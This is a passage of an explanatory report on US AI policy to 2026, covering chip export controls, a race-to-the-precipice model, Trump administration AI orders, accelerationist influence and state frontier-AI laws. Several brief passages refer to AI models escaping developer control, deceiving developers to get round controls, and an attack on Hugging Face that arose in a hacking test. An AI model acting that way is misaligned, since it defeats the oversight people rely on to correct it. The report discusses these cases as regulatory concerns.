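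The lead is probably larger in the abilities that worry governments most. In a July 2026 test of hacking ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). American companies' use of AI in their own research may widen the gap further. But Anthropic complains that Chinese rivals are closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

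### The gap in computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, used the units' cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips the site contained.

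Cottier and Bye estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Production figures, which cover more than a single site, show a similar gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year.

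Chinese companies have more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares all the computing power available to Chinese firms with the total installed in the United States. It models two policies. Under the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through US cloud providers. Under the second, Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting, and withdraws Nvidia's licences to sell its H200 chip to China.

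| US policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips to China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The large US advantage in chips produces a lead of only seven or eight months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls restrict a whole industry more than they restrict any single training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips for one excellent model, but then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers.

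### The chip sales of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration changed its policy several times on which chips China could buy. Nvidia had designed a weakened chip, the H20, to stay within limits that the Biden administration set in 2023. In April the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By October officials had approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025).

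In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. New licensing rules followed in January 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that the rules, together with congressional interest in restricting China's remote access to chips, sent mixed signals about US goals.

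Many people who want AI development to go more slowly opposed these sales. They think a lead gives American developers time to work on safety, and that selling chips to China reduces that time. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic's position is that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down in parallel. Export controls slow China without requiring American companies to go faster.

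The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. That many chips would have roughly 37 times the capacity of the Horinger site. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories with access to H200-class chips could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones for about 50% more.

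David Sacks defended the sales, arguing that a ban would give the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which would use the profits to build better chips and sell them around the world. He said that if China could buy American chips that were good but not the best, its developers would keep writing software for them and remain dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made much the same argument. The argument has some force, because developers who have spent years using Nvidia's software don't switch easily.

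But the Chinese government tried to avoid becoming dependent on American technology. Officials told domestic AI laboratories to run their finished models on Chinese chips, and considered allowing H200s only for advanced research, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*. They also told chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese manufacturers. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted independence.

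Dependence also gives the United States little leverage once the customer has the chips. An H200 in a Chinese data centre will keep working for years, whatever the US government decides. The owner of a rented chip can cut off access, so Sacks's argument works better for cloud services than for exports. But Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud services, like American chips, give Chinese models a platform from which to spread.

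In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying such computing power to Chinese customers, but left the H200 licences in place.

### What a safety rule would cost

Rules differ greatly in how much they slow AI development, though the China argument is often made against regulation in general. A duty to publish a safety plan or report test results occupies a few employees and barely delays research. A six-month halt to training would use up most of a seven- or eight-month lead if China continued at full speed.

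Testing before release falls in between. If the government took a month to examine each model, the public would get every model a month later, but the delays would not add up, because the company could train the next model while it waited. It could also use the unreleased model to speed up its own research. The company would lose a month of sales, which help pay for chips, but that loss is small compared with the effect of selling China three million H200s. It is hard to see why an official would approve those sales but oppose a month of testing because of China, unless Sacks is right about dependence.

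A longer pause might also shorten the American lead by less than the length of the pause. Chinese developers learn from American models, through published research as well as distillation, and they would have less to learn if those models stopped improving. If that halved the speed of Chinese progress, a six-month pause would shorten the lead by three months. Some rules could even protect the lead. Requiring better security for model weights, for example, would make it harder for a foreign government to steal a model that took an American company a year to build.

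China has its own rules, which since August 2023 have required companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch. These rules mostly concern political content, and they have not stopped DeepSeek and its competitors from staying within a year of the frontier.

### How a race erodes safety

Even if a rule did reduce the US lead, that would matter for safety only if leading made the United States safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race among *n* teams to create the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise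 causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill counts for more than willingness to take risks.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the difference between their capabilities. The second team can win by being less careful than the leader, so that its safety level is just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays behind. The leader can be as careful as it likes up to the point where those two amounts are equal, which is:

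s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance to 40%. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
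|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, as one would expect, but surprisingly, so can knowing more about where the teams stand. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from cutting precautions, because the cut probably won't change who wins and will make its own victory more dangerous. A leader who can see a rival close behind knows that caution could lose the race. In some cases, though, more knowledge lowers the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78% if the teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they also know each other's.

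In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers knew almost nothing about where they stood in the race, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models on public benchmarks soon after each release, so they have a better idea of one another's capabilities. Governments need these comparisons to regulate AI, but a leader can also use them to see how little time it has before rivals catch up.

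The model leaves out a lot. In it, the race happens once, the teams can't make agreements, and precautions always slow a team down, although in practice some safety work also makes a product better. But the model does show that a large lead makes the leader safer, which supports export controls, and that this happens only because the leader uses the extra time to take precautions. If Washington rejects every precaution that might shorten the lead, being ahead won't make the US safer.

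A wider gap may also make the country behind more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers who were losing a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to their opponents' latest moves. The experiment tested volunteers rather than governments, but the result suggests that export controls could push Chinese developers to take more risks, even as they give American developers time to be more careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the danger.

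### Whether China would race on

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. They dispute this argument, partly because racing increases many kinds of risk and makes the other side more likely to race.

Invented numbers show how much depends on the risk of catastrophe. Let a country value leading at 100, a rival's lead at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading, which is worth 70 before any risk. A catastrophe can happen only if at least one of them races. The table shows what each choice is worth to the country making it:

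| Choice | 10% risk, rival slows | 10% risk, rival races | 40% risk, rival slows | 40% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 70 | 36 | 70 | 24 |
| Race | 90 | 63 | 60 | 42 |

At a 10% risk, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer the 70 each they get from slowing down together to the 63 each they get from racing. Once the risk passes 30%, as it does at 40%, a country should race only if it expects its rival to. Much of the disagreement about China therefore comes from the earlier disagreement about the odds of catastrophe. People who think the odds are low expect a rival to always be tempted to cheat, while those who think the odds are high believe it needs reassurance that the other side will slow down too.

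Chinese leaders' views on advanced AI are hard to determine. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence. China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and an official Chinese safety framework lists loss of human control among the risks. In 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

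None of this proves that China would hold back if it had the chance to lead. A country that is behind has a reason to praise restraint, and DeepSeek has said that general intelligence is its goal, whatever the government wants. But the claim that China would certainly race on is also unproven, and American policy can affect whether it does.

### Verified limits

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what they may build.

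A limit would need verification, and most proposals start with chips. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of them, few companies can make them, and the buildings that hold them are hard to hide. The Horinger study shows how much outsiders can learn from satellite images without permission, but the top of its estimated range was almost four times the bottom. Satellite images also can't show whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, governments would need inspectors inside the buildings or devices that record how each chip is used.

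Inspections and chips with built-in monitors would both be hard to accept. Inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, so they are unlikely to welcome American chips that contain monitors. The United States would also have worries, because American journalists, courts and employees are more likely to expose a secret project at home than their Chinese counterparts are.

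Arms control treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but didn't provide for inspections, then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. But training runs are harder to count than missiles, and the computing needed to train a given model shrinks every year. If a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips today and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year, it will need about 3,700 in three years. It could therefore be easier to delay such models for a few years by limiting the largest training runs than to maintain a permanent ban.

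Other countries would eventually matter too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects have computing power close to that of the leading American and Chinese companies, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the immediate danger.

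The American lead would make such an agreement less risky for the United States. If inspectors took three months to discover a violation and China needed eight months to catch up, the United States would have time to respond. If the two countries were level, it might discover the violation too late to respond.

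## Federal executive policy in 2025

The Trump administration initially sought no limits on AI, either at home or through an agreement with China. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, removing the basis for requiring developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share their test results. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

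Trump's replacement for Biden's AI order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave three officials 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed. The new order places no obligations on AI companies. It doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and the only fault it names in AI systems is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

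Some of Biden's policy survived the review. The AI Safety Institute stayed open and was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House budget office rewrote the rules on how agencies use AI, but still required them to test a system before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

The action plan later said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is a fair word, because on frontier models the order had required companies to provide little more than information. The administration objected mainly to the regulation that might follow.

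### Vance in Paris

On February 11 Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to world leaders and technology executives at a summit in Paris. Britain hosted the first summit in the series in 2023 and devoted it to AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead.

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance's four main points were that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI should be free from ideological bias, and that its growth should create jobs. Much of his case against regulation matched Andreessen's. He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and that Europe's privacy law imposed endless compliance costs on smaller firms, some of which had blocked European users. He promised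 a level playing field for big tech and "little tech", which is a16z's name for startups.

In the best-known line of the speech, Vance said that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that this did not mean dropping every concern about safety, only that governments should concentrate on the opportunity. But he spent far more time on European regulation and censorship than on anything an AI system might do, and he did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of one.

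The speech made clear to other governments that the United States would not help them write joint limits on AI, though it changed no US rules. The US and British delegations then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its plan on July 23 at a Washington event hosted by a technology policy forum and *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks presents with three other investors. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, traces Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley to the support of venture capitalists who host podcasts. Sacks signed the plan with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser.

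The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) covers innovation, infrastructure, diplomacy and security. It does not bind companies, and most of its recommendations are for federal agencies. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) summarises the three orders Trump signed to go with it. One required agencies to buy only language models that were accurate and ideologically neutral, one sped up permits for data centres, and one set up a programme to export American AI.

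*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center think tank, counts 103 recommendations in the plan. By August 27, 2026, the administration had completed a public deliverable for seven and partly carried out 54. Work on nine more was in progress, and the auditors could not verify anything about the remaining 33. Most of the evidence they found consisted of guidance, task forces, requests for comment and announcements.

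The table covers the six subjects in the plan that bear most directly on the dispute over AI risk. It groups them by the arguments they follow and gives the audit's findings on each.

| Subject | Main recommendation | Record by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerationist arguments** | | |
| Deregulation | Find and remove federal rules that hinder AI, and limit AI funding to states with burdensome laws | A public request for examples of such rules, an order on state laws and a Justice Department task force |
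| Data centres | Simplify environmental permits and offer federal land | Two projects in a fast-track permit process and several federal sites chosen, but no completed data centre |
| Open models | Give startups and academics better access to computing power | Resources for more than 600 research teams, but no new market for computing time |
| **Risk researchers' concerns** | | |
| Interpretability | Start a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI | The audit reports no result |
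| Evaluations | Have CAISI test frontier models for security risks | Published tests of three Chinese models |
| Biosecurity | Enforce the screening of orders for synthetic DNA | No new enforcement system |

### The accelerationist provisions

Besides removing rules that make companies wait, the plan told officials to review the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had opened under Biden, so that none would advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also told them to seek changes to past FTC settlements on the same ground. Private lawsuits remained possible, but the plan weakened one of the government's own means of holding companies liable. This is awkward for the accelerationist case, because Verdon and Sacks both offer liability as the alternative to advance regulation.

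The section on data centres follows Andreessen's complaint about nuclear power more closely. According to this section, American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built up its grid, and the permit system makes it almost impossible to build fast enough. The fast-track process in the table coordinates the many agencies that must approve a large project. The Wilson Center found no evidence yet that it had sped up approvals. Private companies were building enormous data centres anyway, so the plan probably affected where and how fast they could build more than whether they built.

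America's AI Action Plan left the decision to publish a model's weights "fundamentally up to the developer". It gave the usual reasons in favour of publishing, such as that startups would not depend on a single supplier and that researchers could study the weights. It also gave a geopolitical reason, that American open models could become a global standard. Existential-risk researchers object that publication is irreversible.

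### The provisions about risk

The plan acknowledged that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and that this made the behaviour of any particular system hard to predict. MIRI's argument starts from a similar premise. Because of this unpredictability, the plan recommended research on *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside a model), on resistance to hostile inputs, and on *control*, which in AI safety usually means keeping a system from doing damage even if its goals are wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, welcomed these recommendations as the core of the plan.

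But the plan's reason for the research was different from MIRI's. Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so the government wanted to understand them in order to use them more. It could still fund experiments that address MIRI's concerns, because making a model reliable and checking whether it is deceptive both require knowing what it is computing.

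The AI Action Plan's passage on evaluations warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, lists this passage first among the plan's promising recommendations. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, the plan did not include evading human control among the dangers to test for, and treated it only as a subject for research.

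It also explained the tests partly in terms of rivalry, on the grounds that American models were the most advanced and their dangers showed what foreign adversaries would soon have. All of CAISI's published evaluations in the audit are of Chinese models. The Wilson Center could not tell whether any agency had used the findings when buying software or protecting infrastructure.

The administration did least about biosecurity, although its recommendation there was among the most specific. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers must use suppliers that attest to screening their orders. The plan recommended replacing attestation with enforcement and creating a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Thirteen months later the auditors could find neither, though they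 acknowledged that some of the work might be secret. Accelerationist ideas are a poor explanation for this delay, because Andreessen himself wants the government to prepare biological defences and screening DNA orders doesn't slow AI development.

The plan was less of a compromise between two camps than sorting its provisions this way can suggest. a16z also came to propose federal tests for dangerous abilities, and people who do not worry about extinction may still fear a biological attack. Before Trump returned to office, the bipartisan House task force on AI had made 89 recommendations. The House Science Committee (2026) lists many that match the plan, including advancing evaluations. The provisions are good evidence that the administration took some security threats seriously, but much weaker evidence that it took existential risk seriously, since the plan never mentions extinction or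 a permanent loss of human control.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump turned from clearing obstacles to organising research with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a single platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data. Researchers would use it to train models on that data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments.

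The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 240 days to review the robotic laboratories that AI could direct, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one challenge. The order also called for strict vetting of outside users, since some of the data is sensitive.

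The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). That would require growth of about 7% a year, but there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the programme had a first-year cohort of 297 projects by October 2026. By then the department was calling part of the work "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", which seems to have meant AI that makes discoveries, not the uncontrollable system that MIRI wants to ban.

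The order repeatedly makes its instructions conditional on funding from Congress. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, had been making the case to Congress for more funding for months. Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research to Genesis. If those reports are right, the programme has so far advanced some research at the expense of other research.

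Genesis reflects the accelerationists' hopes for AI, but they distrust central planning, and under Genesis a government department chooses the problems, owns the platform and vets the users. Someone who wants to slow down frontier models could support much of this, because Bostrom and Buterin also want governments to pick technologies to speed up. However, they would give protective technologies priority over dangerous ones, which the order does not do.

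### The officials and what they believed

Sacks had the clearest views on AI risk of anyone in the administration, and they were not always dismissive. *OpenAI’s nightmare* (Goldman, 2024) describes posts that Sacks had reportedly deleted by the time Trump chose him. In them he supported faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's stated mission to create artificial general intelligence. He wrote that any real chance of the company succeeding was "a reason for concern", whereas an e/acc founder would more likely have welcomed it.

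Sacks's objection to regulation was more conventional. When Biden signed his order in 2023, Sacks wrote that America's one unparalleled asset was AI innovation in a free and unregulated software market, and that this "just ended". In his August 2025 post against the "Doomer narratives", which New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduces, he said the likeliest dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power", in which companies' safety teams became instruments of government censorship. Verdon and bayeslord also fear centralised control, but Sacks took his example from the moderation of posts on Twitter. He welcomed having five strong American AI companies because competition made such control harder.

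Sacks came closest to e/acc in his hostility to effective altruism. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a small group of donors has spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

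The donations are real, but they don't explain the poll. As the effective altruist writer Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg, most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the subjects the donors mainly pay researchers to study. China also differs from the United States in its economy, its media and what its citizens can safely tell a pollster. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race to China. This concern differs from Verdon's idea that imagining a catastrophe helps to bring it about.

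Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, is its most direct link to Andreessen's firm, a16z. He became a general partner there in 2021, opened its London office in 2023 and left in November 2024, a month before Trump appointed him, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of industry influence. Krishnan's account of the race with China, in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and had little to do with being first to superintelligence. By that measure, the country with the most customers could win without having the most advanced model.

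Kratsios worked on technology policy in Trump's first White House. In 2025 he told an Asia-Pacific meeting that the real revolution would come from what people do with frontier systems, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology than to anything in the *Notes*. In January 2026 he summarized the action plan as three priorities for Congress: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

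Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined the White House science office in 2025, was the plan's main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. He had opposed heavy regulation of AI, but in October 2024 he wrote an article for Time with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, calling for more transparency from frontier developers. This background may help explain why a document with Sacks's name on it discusses at such length how poorly people understand AI, though this is only a guess, because many agencies contribute to such plans.

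Andreessen held no office in 2025. He said in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time since the election at Trump's Florida club, and the Washington Post reported in January that he was recruiting candidates for jobs across the new administration. This gave him an opportunity to fill posts with people who shared his views, but Krishnan, the adviser most obviously connected to Andreessen, credited Sacks with recruiting him.

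Sacks left the White House job in early 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, and Krishnan left that June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that a colleague of both men was continuing their work. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that Andreessen now sits on the science council, as does David Friedberg, Sacks's co-host on *All-In*.

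### Agreement without the doctrine

A government can agree with e/acc that the state should not interfere with AI development without accepting e/acc's reasons. Verdon and bayeslord supported that conclusion with a doctrine whose distinctive ideas include a moral argument from thermodynamics, a distrust of all central steering, and indifference to whether future minds are human. If officials had adopted the doctrine, some of these ideas should appear in what they wrote.

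Federal AI policy in 2025 reflected very little of effective accelerationism's philosophy. In official texts, the administration measured success by American dominance, jobs, security and human flourishing. Verdon measures it by the total intelligence of civilisation, regardless of which country supplies it. Officials also did not share his calm about humans giving way to other minds. Vance told the Paris summit that AI "will never replace human beings". He was talking about work, but he probably would not defend the wider replacement to voters either.

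The administration was also willing to intervene in AI to pursue its own goals, as it did with Genesis and the rule on ideologically neutral models. The plan recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips so that the government could catch smugglers. MIRI's proposed "off switch" for AI would need much the same information.

Accelerationism in the broader sense fits the record much better. Basu describes Sacks's agenda as moving fast, sweeping away regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. Vance's speech and the plan contain most of Andreessen's practical arguments about incumbents, startups and excessive caution. None of those arguments depends on the Crooks relation, and several are much older than e/acc.

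### What else could have caused the policy

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order and linked the promise to banning the use of AI to censor Americans. Forbes identified Verdon that same month, and neither Sacks nor Andreessen had yet endorsed Trump. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The revocation was the most important single act of January 2025, and it can be explained without e/acc's influence and probably without the investors' influence too.

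Opposition to "woke" AI also explains parts of the policy that accelerationism cannot. The action plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. The procurement order lets developers sell a model to the government only if its answers meet certain requirements. This is a milder form of the government power Andreessen fears, and it adds a rule for developers to follow.

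Ordinary Republican deregulation explains most of the rest of the domestic programme. Trump signed an order in 2019 that told agencies to reduce barriers to AI, and his budget office warned them in 2020 against a precautionary approach to regulating it. Both came before e/acc existed. In January 2025 he ordered agencies to cut regulations of every kind, and the action plan cites that order as the basis for its own review. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the Paris speech for its commitment to "permissionless innovation". Adam Thierer, now a scholar at R Street, published a book called *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014.

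Rivalry with China made the programme urgent and explains the export drive and the tests of Chinese models. Rivalry alone cannot explain the choice to deregulate, because Biden also feared Chinese AI and responded with chip controls and a requirement to report large training runs. An official who deregulates in response to China also has to believe that American rules are a serious handicap.

Critics tend to attribute the policy to industry interest. The Revolving Door Project says 12 of the science council's 13 members are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, had invested in Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Companies gained from faster permits and help with exports. But they did not all want the same policy, as Anthropic's disputes with Sacks show, and an investor who would profit from an argument may also believe it. Industry interest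 better explains which measures advanced quickly, since wealthy companies pressed for data centres but not for DNA screening.

These explanations overlap, and together they would probably have produced most of the 2025 policy without e/acc. The movement may also have had an influence that is harder to trace, by giving founders and investors a cheerful way to say that AI should go faster and by helping to make "doomer" an insult that officials were happy to use.

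The strongest evidence that accelerationist ideas mattered is that Trump might have followed Musk instead of Sacks. In December 2024 Musk was at least as close to Trump as Sacks was. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and supported SB 1047, a failed California bill to regulate the largest models. Goldman notes that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute hoped Musk's influence would lead to stronger safety standards. If Musk had been in charge of AI policy, Trump would still have had his promise to keep, but he might have used the order that replaced Biden's to ask developers to test their models or report what they found. Trump gave the job to Sacks, who had believed in a free market for software long before he wrote about "doomers".

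## The fight over state AI laws

When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended the federal reporting rules. States could still write their own, because a state can regulate business within its borders unless federal law prevents it, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models. California was in a strong position to do so because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. In 2025, supporters of requiring developers to publish safety plans therefore went to state legislatures, while opponents asked Congress or the president to block such rules.

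States have passed hundreds of AI laws, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from October 2026. Most concern everyday harms, such as deceptive election videos, fake sexual images and software that screens job applicants, and only a few deal with catastrophe.

### The frontier laws

The first serious attempt was SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to include a shutdown mechanism, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while OpenAI, Meta, a16z and several Democrats in Congress opposed it.

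Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, because a small specialised model could do as much harm. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more disclosure and protection for whistleblowers.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, largely follows that advice. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model that escapes its developer's control. Biden's order had also covered loss of control, and SB 53 brought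 it back into American law.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the rest close to SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (New York, in force from January 2027) |
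|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Yes, with yearly outside audits | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
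| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither surviving law lets an official stop a release, and the fines are small for companies with billions in revenue. The reporting duty also has gaps. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They may also have to report a model that deceives them to get round its controls, unless it does so during a test designed to produce that behaviour. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and began in a hacking test.

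Illinois has since passed its own law on the largest developers. Massachusetts legislators are negotiating a bill that could require independent evaluations, which would go further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The ten-year moratorium

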